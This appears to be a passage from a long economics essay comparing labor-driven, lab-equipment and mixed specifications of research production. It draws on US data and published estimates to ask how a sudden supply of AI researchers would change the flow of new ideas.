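In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell raises a problem that does not depend on an exact value of b. If a fixed number of researchers per product sustains steady progress, then halving the number of products and reassigning the researchers doubles the rate of progress in each remaining product. The economy loses variety only once but keeps the faster progress. In almost all these models, an economy that shrank its range of products quickly enough could produce unlimited output in almost no time. Trammell finds this implausible because any country or large firm could have tried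 it. Young's original model avoids the problem by assuming that extra researchers on the same product soon add very little.

Evidence from individual products has not settled the matter. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that steady progress on individual products has required more and more research, which seems to favor the semi-endogenous reply. Trammell points to an answer from Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who suggest that entrepreneurs may replace a product once it becomes too hard to improve. Research would then get harder within each product but not across the economy.

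### Testing the replies on US data

Kruse-Andersen built a model that contains both replies as special cases and tested it on US data from 1953 to 2014. He chose the United States because much of the growth elsewhere came from catching up with the leader. He used a long period because the two replies can look identical over a short one.

The model's lab-equipment equation sets research input equal to R/(A·Q), where R is the amount of goods spent on research, A is the level of technology, and Q is the number of product varieties. A given amount of goods therefore becomes less effective in research as technology advances and the number of varieties grows. If the ratio of capital to output is constant, the growth rate of technology depends on productivity, the share of GDP spent on research, and employment, all of which can be measured.

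The research share, productivity and employment all drift over the decades, and ordinary regressions on drifting series often show relationships that do not exist. Kruse-Andersen therefore tested for cointegration, which means that some weighted combination of the series keeps returning to a stable level even though each one wanders. Productivity and employment should have weight in that combination if ideas get harder to find, but not if product variety dilutes research exactly, because growth then depends on the research share alone.

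The tests rejected exact dilution and supported the semi-endogenous model. Kruse-Andersen (2017), the first version of the study, forecast that long-run growth in US output per worker would settle between zero and 1.1 percent a year. The published version, Kruse-Andersen (2023), extends the data to 2018 and again rejects exact dilution, but it also supports varieties of the model other than the semi-endogenous one. It forecasts that the productivity slowdown will continue for decades.

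Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt, whose method Kruse-Andersen extended, had reached the opposite conclusion. They found that US productivity growth had stayed steady while growth in research input had not, which fits the product-variety reply better. Kruse-Andersen attributes much of their result to a one-time jump in the research share at the end of the 1950s. In *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, Herzer (2020) reviewed 17 studies that compare the two replies ("Schumpeterian" is a common name for the product-variety models). He found much support for product variety, but flaws in every study.

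One of these flaws is in the test for whether a series drifts. The share of researchers in US employment roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, yet a standard version of the test classifies it as stable. When Herzer included four earlier years in the test instead of one, it correctly detected a drift. Several studies had also filled long gaps in their research data by interpolation. Herzer avoided both problems in his own tests, which covered the United States and 19 other OECD countries from 1980 to 2014, and found strong evidence for the semi-endogenous reply.

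Kruse-Andersen measured research by spending and Herzer by the number of researchers. Their agreement strengthens the case that ideas get harder to find, but it does not show which of the two inputs produces ideas.

### Why both specifications fit the same history

The reason is that research spending and the number of researchers are normally tied together. With a constant ratio of capital to output, the production function for goods reduces to

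Y = c·A·L

where c is a constant. Let research spending be a share s of output, so that R = s·c·A·L, and let researchers be a share q of the workforce, so that S = q·L. If s and q move together, their ratio is constant, and

R = k·A·S, where k = c·s/q

Research spending is then proportional to ideas times researchers. Now take a lab-equipment equation in which ideas get harder to find at the rate β + λ and substitute this expression for R:

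Ȧ = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β−λ) = θ·(k·A·S)^λ·A^(1−β−λ) = (θ·k^λ)·S^λ·A^(1−β)

With β + λ in place of β, the two A^λ terms in the lab-equipment equation cancel, leaving the labor-driven equation with β. Only the constant differs, and it has to be estimated from the data anyway. The two models therefore produce the same path of ideas, year by year. Their growth formulas also agree, since λn/((β + λ) − λ) = λn/β.

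Kruse-Andersen's model contains the same cancellation. He divides research goods by A at the start, and his final equation has only the research share and the number of workers in place of the goods. His estimates can show how fast ideas get harder to find, but they would be the same if the true input were researchers.

The shares s and q move together if researchers' pay keeps pace with output per worker and wages remain a constant fraction of research budgets. In practice they have moved together only loosely. The share of researchers tripled over a period in which the spending share changed little after the 1950s. But a steady difference in trend does not show which equation is right, because both can fit the growth of ideas with a suitable β. Suppose that λ is 1 and that the workforce, the share of researchers and the stock of ideas each grow by 1 percent a year. The number of researchers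 then grows by 2 percent a year, and the labor-driven equation fits if β is 2. If the spending share also grows by 1 percent, research spending grows by 3 percent, and the lab-equipment equation fits if β is 3. If the spending share is constant, research spending grows by 2 percent, and the required β is 2.

An estimate of β is therefore meaningful only together with the input used to obtain it. Suppose someone estimates β at 0.5 from the number of researchers and puts it into the lab-equipment formula with λ at 1. The denominator is then −0.5, which implies explosive growth. If the two shares have moved together, the correct β for this formula is 1.5, so the denominator is 0.5 and growth does not explode.

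In the mixed specification, the matching value is β + γλ, so any share of goods between 0 and 1 can fit the same history. The table starts from a β of 3 in the labor-driven case and sets λ to 1. All three rows fit that history and give the same long-run growth, but their predictions differ when one input changes without the other.

| Specification | β that fits the same history | Flow of ideas if only researchers double | Flow of ideas if only research goods double |
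|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-driven | 3 | 2 times | No change |
| Mixed, γ = 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Lab-equipment | 4 | No change | 2 times |

The lab-equipment row holds R fixed when the number of researchers doubles. In the full equation of the 1991 paper, R includes the work of the people in the laboratory, so doubling all research labor with the same machines would raise R by about half.

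Economists can tell the specifications apart only when the number of researchers and output stop moving together. This happens briefly in recessions and booms, but productivity data are noisy and research takes years to pay off. Kruse-Andersen's method sets these short-run movements aside to estimate the long-run relationship. A clearer test would be a country that gained many scientists while its output and research budgets stayed the same. The flow of ideas would jump if the labor-driven specification were right and would barely move if research depended on goods alone. The reverse case would be a country that grew much richer, perhaps from oil, and spent the money on better-equipped laboratories without hiring more researchers. AI could produce either case, the first by doing research itself and the second by raising output in the rest of the economy.

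## Measuring research goods and research labor

Statistical agencies record research mainly as money spent, so an economist has to divide a research budget by a price before using it in the idea production function. The labor specification uses researchers' pay, which gives the number of researchers the budget could hire, while the lab-equipment specification uses the price of goods, which gives the quantity of goods it could buy.

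### One budget, two deflators

A price used this way is a deflator. Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on research and a researcher costs $100,000. Over the next 30 years, spending grows by 6 percent a year, researchers' pay by 4 percent and the price of goods by 2 percent.

| | Today | In 30 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $100 million | $574 million | 6.0% |
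| Effective researchers (spending ÷ pay) | 1,000 | 1,771 | 1.9% |
| Research goods at today's prices (spending ÷ price of goods) | $100 million | $317 million | 3.9% |

The same budget lies behind both of the lower rows, but research goods grow about 2 percentage points a year faster. That gap is the growth of real wages, since pay rises by 4 percent and prices by 2. With E for spending, w for pay and P for the price of goods,

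E/P = (E/w)·(w/P)

The last term is the real wage. As long as real wages rise, research goods grow faster than effective researchers, regardless of the budget. On a balanced growth path, real wages grow at the same rate as A, which is why the two specifications can fit the same history.

Official statistics on research usually adjust for the price of goods. According to SSTI's *How has the relationship between GDP and R&D changed since the 1950s?*, US research spending has risen nearly 16,000 percent since 1955 in nominal dollars and about 1,670 percent after inflation, or a little over 4 percent a year. If researchers' pay outpaced prices by 1.5 percent a year over that period, the number of effective researchers grew less than 3 percent a year.

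The price of research goods can also move very differently from prices in general. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) gives the example of DNA sequencing, whose cost fell even faster than the cost of computing under Moore's Law. A genetics laboratory with a constant budget could therefore sequence far more DNA each year, but deflating its spending by a general price index would miss most of that increase. The lab-equipment model avoids this difficulty by assuming that research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy.

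### The estimate by Bloom and colleagues

The best-known estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find deflates research spending by wages. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research results with research effort for the US economy as a whole and for individual industries, products and firms. The narrower cases matter because of the product-variety reply that research gets harder for the whole economy but not within each product.

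For the whole economy, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured results by TFP growth in each decade. They measured effort by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing US investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly research but includes software, books and films. In the working-paper version (2017), they found that the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or by 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth had fallen somewhat. TFP growth per effective researcher, which they call research productivity, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year.

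When λ is 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP). With research productivity falling about 5 percent a year and TFP growing about 1.5 percent, β is above 3. The working paper gives a β of 3.4. The published figure for 1930 to 2015 is 3.1, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses.

College graduates' average pay is an imperfect deflator. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, which would make average pay rise more slowly than the pay of a person of constant ability. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person as the deflator and got similar results. Their medical cases need no deflator because they use counts of publications and clinical trials to measure effort. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people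 for each cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one, although this ratio had risen in the previous decade.

Bloom and colleagues argue that wages are the right deflator for research spending even if research relies on equipment. In the 1991 lab-equipment model, for example, a constant population can sustain constant growth forever. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, research spending measured in goods also grows by 2 percent a year. Dividing the growth rate by research goods would therefore show research productivity falling by 2 percent a year, which would wrongly suggest that ideas were getting harder to find. Wages also rise by 2 percent a year, so deflating by wages gives a constant number of effective researchers and constant research productivity.

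Bloom and colleagues wanted to know whether a constant population can sustain constant growth, and their method works for that question under either specification. But the value of β depends on which input is used. In the example just given, β is 0 for effective researchers and 1 for goods.

The blog Nintil repeated the exercise with consumer prices as the deflator and found that the conclusion held. This was bound to happen if real wages were rising, because research goods then grow faster than effective researchers, so research productivity falls faster as well.

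### Values for the worked examples

The published estimate of 3.1 needs two adjustments. Multiplying it by labor's share, 0.6, converts it from TFP to labor-augmenting A and gives the labor-driven value:

β = 0.6 × 3.1 = 1.86

The lab-equipment specification fits the same history with a β that is higher by λ, here 1:

β = 1.86 + 1 = 2.86

The same values can be calculated from growth rates. If TFP grows by a steady 1.5 percent a year, A and real wages grow by 2.5 percent. With a β of 3.1 in TFP terms, effective researchers have to grow by 3.1 × 1.5, or 4.65 percent a year, to sustain this growth. Research goods then grow by 4.65 + 2.5, or 7.15 percent. Dividing each rate by the 2.5 percent growth of A gives 1.86 for researchers and 2.86 for research goods.

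The remaining worked examples use these two values instead of the round numbers 3 and 4, and use 1.86 + γ for the mixed specification. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, A eventually grows by 0.54 percent a year under all three values.

The choice of λ hardly affects this forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Bloom and colleagues' β falls from 3.1 to 2.4 if λ is three-quarters. The labor-driven value is then 1.44, the lab-equipment value is 2.19, and long-run growth is 0.52 percent.

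The two values of β differ by the full λ only if real wages grew as fast as A. If A had grown by 2.5 percent a year and real wages by only 2, the gap would be 0.8 instead of 1. For a single industry, the gap can be much smaller, because researchers' pay follows the whole economy rather than the industry's own progress. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35 percent a year while effective research on chips grew by 6.8 percent, so β is about 0.2. If real wages grew by 2 percent a year, research goods grew by roughly 9 percent, which raises β only to about 0.25.

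The two decimal places come from the arithmetic and don't indicate precision. Bloom and colleagues attribute all TFP growth to the research they measure, an assumption that *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, calls unsupported. Epoch AI cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that privately funded research contributed only 0.2 percentage points of the 0.8 percent annual TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes a similar amount to public research. The rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. If research accounts for only half of TFP growth over the whole period, the same rise in research effort produced half as much progress, and the labor-driven β doubles to about 3.7.

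Statistical estimation is also unlikely to show whether researchers or research goods are the right input, because it struggles to detect any effect of research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reviewed methods for estimating these equations and applied them to US productivity and to software. They report that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect.

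### What research budgets buy

The mixed specification also needs a value for γ, the share of goods. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, γ equals the share of goods in research costs. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, asks companies about these costs. According to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, companies paid for $681 billion of research in the United States in 2023, as follows:

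| Cost | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 338.9 | 49.8% |
| Stock-based pay | 83.3 | 12.2% |
| Temporary staff and on-site contractors | 27.9 | 4.1% |
| Materials and supplies | 36.9 | 5.4% |
| Depreciation | 24.1 | 3.5% |
| Equipment charged as a current expense | 11.1 | 1.6% |
| Rented facilities and equipment | 11.0 | 1.6% |
| Research contracts, other services, royalties and all other costs | 147.6 | 21.7% |

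Pay in its various forms comes to 66 percent, and recognizable goods to 12 percent. The last row mixes the two, since a contract with an outside laboratory pays for both its staff and its supplies. If these costs divide between people and goods in the same proportions as the rest, γ is about 0.16. If they were all goods, it would be 0.34. The matching β for the mixed specification is then between about 2.0 and 2.2.

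About 60 percent of income in the economy as a whole goes to labor, so business research is more labor-intensive than production in general. This supports Romer's view that research relies more heavily on people and counts against the 1991 model's assumption that laboratories and factories use the same mix of inputs.

The proportions vary between industries. Gowder, writing for the innovation nonprofit SSTI, found that manufacturers have much higher costs for materials and depreciation than other companies, which pay their researchers more in stock. At companies with fewer than ten employees, materials, equipment and depreciation make up 11 percent of research costs, similar to the overall share, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*. The survey leaves out universities and government laboratories, but businesses carried out about three-quarters of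 the research counted in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

The business survey also shows how much the number of effective researchers can differ from a headcount. Salaries, benefits and stock came to about $240,000 for each full-time-equivalent research employee. At that rate, the $722 billion of research that companies performed in 2023 would have paid for about 3 million people, but the companies employed 1.95 million. If the ratio between the two measures is constant, it has no effect on β, which depends only on how fast the input grows.

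Research may need more goods even if γ is low. If people and equipment are complements, an input that takes a small part of the budget today could still limit research.

### Purchases and equipment already in place

The table includes depreciation because NCSES leaves purchases of long-lived assets out of research expense and counts their loss of value over time instead. If a company buys a $1 million microscope that lasts ten years, it adds about $100,000 to its research expense in each of those years.

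In 2023, companies spent $38 billion on long-lived assets for research in the United States, including $23.5 billion on machinery and equipment. Depreciation, including that on research done for outside customers, was about $27 billion, so companies were adding to their research capital faster than it lost value, at least in dollars. Counting purchases instead of depreciation would raise the share of goods in all this research only from 12.3 to 13.6 percent.

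Measuring research goods as a stock of equipment rather than a yearly flow of purchases affects forecasts more than cost shares. In the textbook lab-equipment equation, R is a flow of goods that are used up in the year they are bought. This describes chemicals well, but a microscope lasts for years. On a balanced growth path, the flow and the stock grow at the same rate, so either gives the same long-run estimate of β.

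They part ways when budgets change suddenly. Suppose a laboratory's equipment loses a tenth of its value each year and the laboratory doubles its purchases. The flow is twice as large at once, but the stock is only 10 percent larger after one year, 41 percent after five and 65 percent after ten. An economist who wants to measure the stock has to build it up from past purchases, as some have done for US research capital. ("R&D capital" in national accounts means something else, the accumulated value of past research, which is closer to A than to a room full of instruments.)

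### When more money raises scientists' pay

Spending is a good measure of research input only if more money buys more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most research spending goes to salaries, and that higher pay does little to increase the number of scientists and engineers. When the government spends more on research, some of the money therefore pays the same people more for the same work.

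Goolsbee found in US survey data on earnings that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, saw no such gains. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation for the result. Companies without government money also had to pay more for their scientists, so public research displaced some private research.

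Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Suppose, for example, that a program raises research spending by 10 percent and scientists' pay by 4 percent, and that pay is two-thirds of research costs. The same research then costs 2.7 percent more, so the amount of research rises by only 7.1 percent. Using the 10 percent rise in spending as the measure overstates the increase in research by 40 percent.

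Dividing by the price of goods does not correct this, because that price has not changed. Dividing by the average pay of all graduates corrects little of it, since most graduates are not scientists. Scientists' own pay would be a better deflator for the labor part of the budget, but may still not be enough. Bloom and colleagues argue that spending already adjusts for talent, because less able recruits earn less and so add less to the total. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that this adjustment may be incomplete, because an additional researcher may be less productive than the average one.

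The error is probably modest for estimates that cover many decades. If scientists' pay had risen by half relative to other graduates' pay since the 1930s, the 4.3 percent annual growth in effective researchers would fall by only about half a percentage point. Over a few years, the error can be much larger if funding jumps, because training a scientist takes so long.

Goolsbee's finding that extra research money raised scientists' pay relative to other people's suggests that research depends on people whose numbers cannot be increased quickly by spending more, as the labor-driven specification assumes. In the lab-equipment model, extra research money would not raise scientists' relative pay, because laboratories draw on the same people and machines as the rest of the economy.

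## Research goods and research labor as complements

The mixed specification has so far combined goods and researchers as R^γ·S^(1−γ), which sets their elasticity of substitution at 1. This implies that a laboratory short of researchers could always compensate by buying enough equipment. Goolsbee's evidence that the number of scientists is hard to increase quickly makes this assumption risky, and a more general equation does not require it.

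### A research function for any elasticity

The general form uses the formula from the example of the biologists and microscopes, with weights of γ and 1 − γ instead of one-half each:

Ȧ = θ·[γ·R^ρ + (1−γ)·S^ρ]^(λ/ρ)·A^(1−β), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Here R and S are indexes equal to 1 in a base year. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, γ is the share of goods in research costs in that year. Without a base year, the meaning of γ would depend on whether one counted goods in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

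The earlier specifications are special cases. As before, γ = 0 gives the labor-driven equation and γ = 1 gives the lab-equipment equation. For γ between 0 and 1, the bracket approaches the Cobb-Douglas form R^γ·S^(1−γ) as ε approaches 1.

When ε differs from 1, the share of goods in research costs changes as laboratories become better equipped. If each input earns what it adds to research, then

spending on goods / spending on labor = (γ/(1−γ))·(R/S)^ρ

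Suppose goods start with a third of the research budget and the elasticity of substitution, ε, is 0.76, which makes ρ about −0.32. If the quantity of goods per researcher doubles, the share of goods falls to 29 percent, because their price relative to wages falls by more than half. With an elasticity of 1 the share would stay at a third, and with a higher elasticity it would rise. Data on research budgets can therefore help economists estimate ε.

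### The estimate for the United States

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, used both budgets and research results to estimate ε for the United States from 1968 to 2019. They measured new ideas by annual patent applications rather than productivity growth, because productivity growth is sometimes negative and also responds to things other than research, such as customers moving between firms.

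Research labor was measured as the hours worked by people in occupations such as scientist, engineer and programmer, using a monthly household survey. This measure is loose because it includes computer support staff and drafters, but narrower counts of researchers show a similar upward trend.

Research capital is the stock that corresponds to the flow of research goods. Growiec and his co-authors calculated it from inflation-adjusted government figures on research investment. For each year, they added new investment and subtracted 15 percent of the existing stock for depreciation.

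| Series | Average growth per year, 1968–2019 |
|---|---|
| Patent applications | 3.2% |
| Patents in force | 2.4% |
| Research capital | 3.4% |
| Research labor | 2.1% |

They then estimated the research function, which links the inputs to patent applications, together with the equation for relative spending. In the spending equation, the yearly cost of a unit of capital is the real interest rate plus 15 percent depreciation. Since ε appears in both equations, its estimated value has to fit both the patent data and the spending data.

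Each input's productivity can also change over time. An hour of research may yield more than it used to, and a modern telescope does far more than Galileo's. Suppose capital's share of research costs falls while capital per researcher rises. The two inputs may be complements, or they may be substitutes and capital may have become less productive. Because nobody observes these productivities directly, data on prices and quantities cannot separate the two explanations without an assumption about how productivity changes.

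Growiec and his co-authors tried several assumptions and preferred two versions, in which the productivity of research labor grows at a steady rate while that of research capital can follow a wave around its trend. One version sets γ to one-third and gives an elasticity of 0.79. The other estimates γ at 0.42 and gives an elasticity of 0.76. Both elasticities are statistically significantly below 1.

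In these versions, the productivity of research labor rises by 1.1 percent a year. The productivity of research capital held back the growth of patenting until the early 1980s, then added to it strongly as laboratories adopted computers and the internet, and had little effect after about 2010. Apart from these swings, the productivity of research capital trends downward by 1.6 percent a year in one version and 1.3 percent in the other.

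After adding these trends to the growth of the inputs, effective research labor grew by about 3.2 percent a year and effective research capital by only about 2 percent, reversing their original order. Growiec and colleagues conclude that capital has been the scarce input. In their view, finding ideas takes more sophisticated equipment, and it is not simply that ideas have become harder to find. They suggest that governments could get more research by supporting investment in such equipment, not necessarily by adding research staff.

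### How firm is the elasticity?

The same table of results has six versions in which ε is free to vary:

| Productivity of research labor | Productivity of research capital | Elasticity (ε) | Clearly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Constant | 0.84 | No |
| Growth at a changing rate | Constant | 2.53 | No |
| Steady growth | Steady growth | 0.74 | No |
| Growth at a changing rate | Growth at a changing rate | 0.99 | No |
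| Steady growth | Wave, γ = 1/3 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Steady growth | Wave, γ estimated | 0.76 | Yes |

The evidence for complements therefore depends on including the wave. It is worth including because the versions with it fit the data much better. In the versions without it, the errors tend to persist for many years, which suggests that the model leaves something out.

But a flexible wave can also fit changes that have nothing to do with equipment. Patent applications rose sharply from the mid-1980s, and Growiec and his co-authors acknowledge that firms may have become more inclined to patent their inventions. The model has no separate term for this, so some of the effect could appear as a change in the productivity of research capital.

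The historical data also contain little variation to learn from, because capital per researcher grew by 1.3 percent a year and so roughly doubled over the whole period. The next table shows how much research input rises when goods increase and the number of researchers stays the same, with γ set to one-third.

| Increase in research goods | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.76 | ε = 1 | ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
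| 2 times | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 19.5 |

When research goods double, the four elasticities give almost the same result, and a small error in counting ideas over half a century would hide the difference. For a hundredfold increase, the results differ by a factor of ten, but no data cover a change of that size. Budgets are better evidence than output because the cost share changes noticeably even when goods only double. However, the cost of capital in these budgets is an estimate that leaves out changes in the price of equipment relative to other goods.

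Growiec and his co-authors repeated the estimation with two other measures of ideas. With productivity growth, the best-fitting versions give an elasticity of about 0.6, while the simpler ones again give about 1. With heavily cited patents, for which the data end in 2009, most versions give between 0.5 and 0.8. One version that also estimates γ gives 0.84, statistically indistinguishable from 1.

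An earlier version of the study, *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?* (2022), also reported the range of 0.7 to 0.8. The 2023 version is a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City working paper. More independent support comes from *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), a US Census Bureau working paper whose estimates also favor complements. An elasticity somewhat below 1 is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but a Cobb-Douglas research function remains possible.

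### Is research capital the scarce input?

The evidence that capital is scarce is weaker than the evidence that the inputs are complements. Research capital grew faster than research labor, so including it makes research look less productive. With a weight of one-third on capital and an elasticity of 1, the combined input grew by 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent for labor alone. Patent applications per unit of input then rose by 0.7 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent.

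Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen steeply. Growiec and his co-authors reached a different result mainly because they measured research output by the number of new patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues used the growth rate of productivity. The closest equivalent to a growth rate in the patent data is the ratio of applications to patents in force, which rose by only 0.8 percent a year. By that measure, research productivity fell by 1.3 percent a year with labor as the only input and by 1.7 percent with capital included.

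Growiec and his co-authors estimated a research function with no stock of ideas on the right-hand side. In the notation used here, β is therefore 1, apart from any help from old ideas that appears in the productivity terms. Constant research productivity in their sense means that a fixed research effort yields the same number of new ideas every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. So even if each new idea is no harder to find than the last, steady exponential growth still requires ever more research.

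When they used productivity growth as the measure of ideas, their results were closer to those of Bloom and colleagues. The productivity of research labor fell by 2.5 percent a year and that of research capital by about 3 percent. They suggest that obstacles to putting inventions into use may explain part of this fall.

Evidence from individual firms gives some support to using patents to measure new ideas. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2025) presents a study that followed the patents of all US firms over 46 years. The study found that patents per researcher had increased, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patenting, and that the link between patents and growth had been fairly stable. This makes it less likely that firms are only filing more patents without producing more ideas. But patents per researcher measure the number of new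 ideas rather than a growth rate, so they cannot show that a fixed research effort would sustain exponential growth.

A more serious difficulty is that measured "research capital" includes researchers' pay. The investment figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which values the research that organizations do for their own use by adding up what it costs to produce, as Guci, Medeiros and van Duym (2025) explain in *Concepts, Data, and Methods for Preparing Experimental ... R&D Production Statistics*. If a company hires ten more chemists and buys no instruments, its measured research capital still rises.

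The series therefore records accumulated research spending, so the estimated elasticity may describe how well today's researchers combine with the results of past research rather than with equipment. Concluding that laboratories lack sophisticated equipment would require data on the equipment itself.

The 15 percent depreciation rate also matters. Growiec and his co-authors found that different constant rates, from 0 to 40 percent, changed the long-run growth of research capital by only about one percentage point. A rising rate would have a larger effect. Ando, Bessen and Wang, in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and concluded that research must have been going out of date faster. If the depreciation rate had climbed from 15 to 30 percent between 1968 and 2019, research capital would have grown by about 2.2 percent a year instead of 3.4, barely faster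 than research labor. That would make scarcity more plausible. However, BEA figures imply that the depreciation rate has declined since the late 1950s.

*The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* points to researchers as the scarce input. It reports that inputs other than labor grew much faster than the research workforce and accounted for at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s. If labor and the other inputs are complements, this imbalance slows the growth of ideas, because the abundant inputs add less and less.

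Suppose that research goods grow by 5 percent a year and the number of researchers by 2 percent, with γ at one-third and ε at 0.75. The combined input initially grows by 3 percent a year. After a century, the weight of goods has fallen from 33 to 16 percent, and the combined input grows by 2.5 percent a year. Its growth rate eventually approaches 2 percent, the growth rate of the number of researchers.

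The long-run growth formula for the mixed specification then changes from λn/(β − γλ) to λn/β. With γ at one-third, the β that fits history is about 2.19, so a workforce growing by 1 percent a year supports idea growth of 0.46 percent instead of 0.54. This limit would not hold if researchers' productivity rose quickly enough to keep pace with the goods. Growiec and his co-authors estimated such a rise, at 1.1 percent a year, and it is also what makes capital look scarce in their results. Without the estimated productivity trends, labor grew more slowly than capital.

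### Laboratories that lost their equipment

National statistics rarely show the effect of changing research capital alone, but accidents sometimes do. In 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university put the cost at $4 million, but one of the scientists thought the worst loss was the genetic strains, which had taken 14 years to develop.

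Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected 102 such events from 1980 to 2012, including fires, floods, equipment failures and attacks by activists. They left out events that killed or injured people and those that seemed to result from the scientists' carelessness. They used news reports and a survey of scientists to find out what each laboratory had lost.

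They matched each of the 244 heads of damaged laboratories with a similar scientist elsewhere who had suffered no loss. The two groups had published at the same rate before the disasters. Afterward, the affected scientists published 16 percent less, or about 0.6 fewer papers a year. Their output weighted by journal standing fell by 18 percent. The gap had still not closed up to 20 years later.

Several comparisons suggest that the lost equipment and materials caused the decline. Scientists with undamaged laboratories in the same departments had no significant drop in output, nor did those with losses below $100,000. Losses between $100,000 and $1 million reduced weighted output by about 20 percent, and losses between $1 million and $10 million reduced it by about 26 percent. The decline appeared in papers that listed the laboratory head last, the usual place for the person who provides the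 laboratory, but not in papers that listed the head first. Stress or lost motivation would probably have reduced both kinds of paper.

The kind of loss mattered more than its monetary value. When scientists lost only things that laboratories can buy, their output dipped for about two years and then returned to nearly its expected level. When the loss included instruments, animals or samples they had developed themselves, their output stayed about 24 percent lower on average, and they moved more often to new topics. Those in older laboratories were more likely to recover, perhaps because some of what they lost was already out of date. Baruffaldi and Gaessler caution that this comparison is less secure than the main result, because laboratories with different kinds of losses may differ in other ways.

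The finding complicates the division between goods and labor. In the model that Baruffaldi and Gaessler use, a scientist creates specialized capital by spending time with ordinary equipment. This capital is physical, but it takes years of research labor to create, so a larger budget cannot replace it quickly. The lab-equipment specification therefore describes specialized capital badly, though it describes ordinary equipment well.

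An older study, *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016), found less lasting damage from the loss of physical capital. It compared Allied bombing with the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists. Losing 10 percent of physical capital temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of the scientists caused a persistent reduction of 0.2 standard deviations. Waldinger studied whole departments, which can rebuild and recruit, whereas Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals who had lost years of their own work.

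For small losses, the ratio of these two effects should equal the ratio of the inputs' shares in research. A ratio of 1 to 4 implies a γ of 0.2, which is within the range of 0.16 to 0.34 from US business research costs. The match may be partly coincidence, since bombed buildings are not a representative sample of research goods.

Neither study measures the elasticity of substitution. If γ is one-third, an 18 percent fall in output implies that a laboratory lost 45 percent of its capital if ε is 1, or 43 percent if ε is 0.76. Estimates of the damage are far too rough to distinguish the two cases. The disasters show that physical capital matters to research even when the scientists remain, which rules out a labor-only equation for the laboratories in the study.

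A 1989 fire at the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest breeder of laboratory mice, provides a closer test of substitution. It killed about 400,000 mice and caused a shortage across North America. *Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) traces the effects on scientists who used particular strains. The shortage hit scientists without substitutes hardest, and it pushed those affected toward topics new to them.

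### From the whole economy to one field

An economy-wide elasticity of substitution between research goods and labor reflects both substitution within laboratories and shifts between fields. For example, one field might need exactly one unit of goods per researcher and another exactly three. If 100 researchers are split evenly between the fields, they use 200 units. If the supply rises to 250 units, moving 25 researchers from the first field to the second uses all of it. Goods per researcher rise across the economy, although no laboratory has substituted goods for labor.

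An aggregate elasticity of 0.76 is therefore compatible with almost no substitution within each field, or with easy substitution in some fields and none in others. Growiec and his co-authors name differences between sectors as a subject for future work.

The elasticity also depends on how long researchers have to adjust. They can move to better-equipped fields over a few decades, as some retire and students choose different subjects, but a chemist cannot become a geneticist in a month. Data spanning 50 years mostly reflect these slow adjustments. If one input suddenly became abundant in a single field, the elasticity over the next few years could be much lower than 0.76.

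Even within a field, whether research goods and labor are complements depends on what counts as the research good. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58 when the good is computing power and about zero when it is the number of experiments near the scale of the leading models.

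## What a sudden supply of AI researchers does under each specification

Suppose AI systems that can do everything a human researcher does become available overnight and multiply research labor by M. Assume for now that they cost nothing to run and that laboratories keep their existing instruments, materials and buildings. Research labor, S, then rises from 1 to M while research goods, R, stay at 1. For any elasticity, the research function gives the immediate jump in the flow of ideas.

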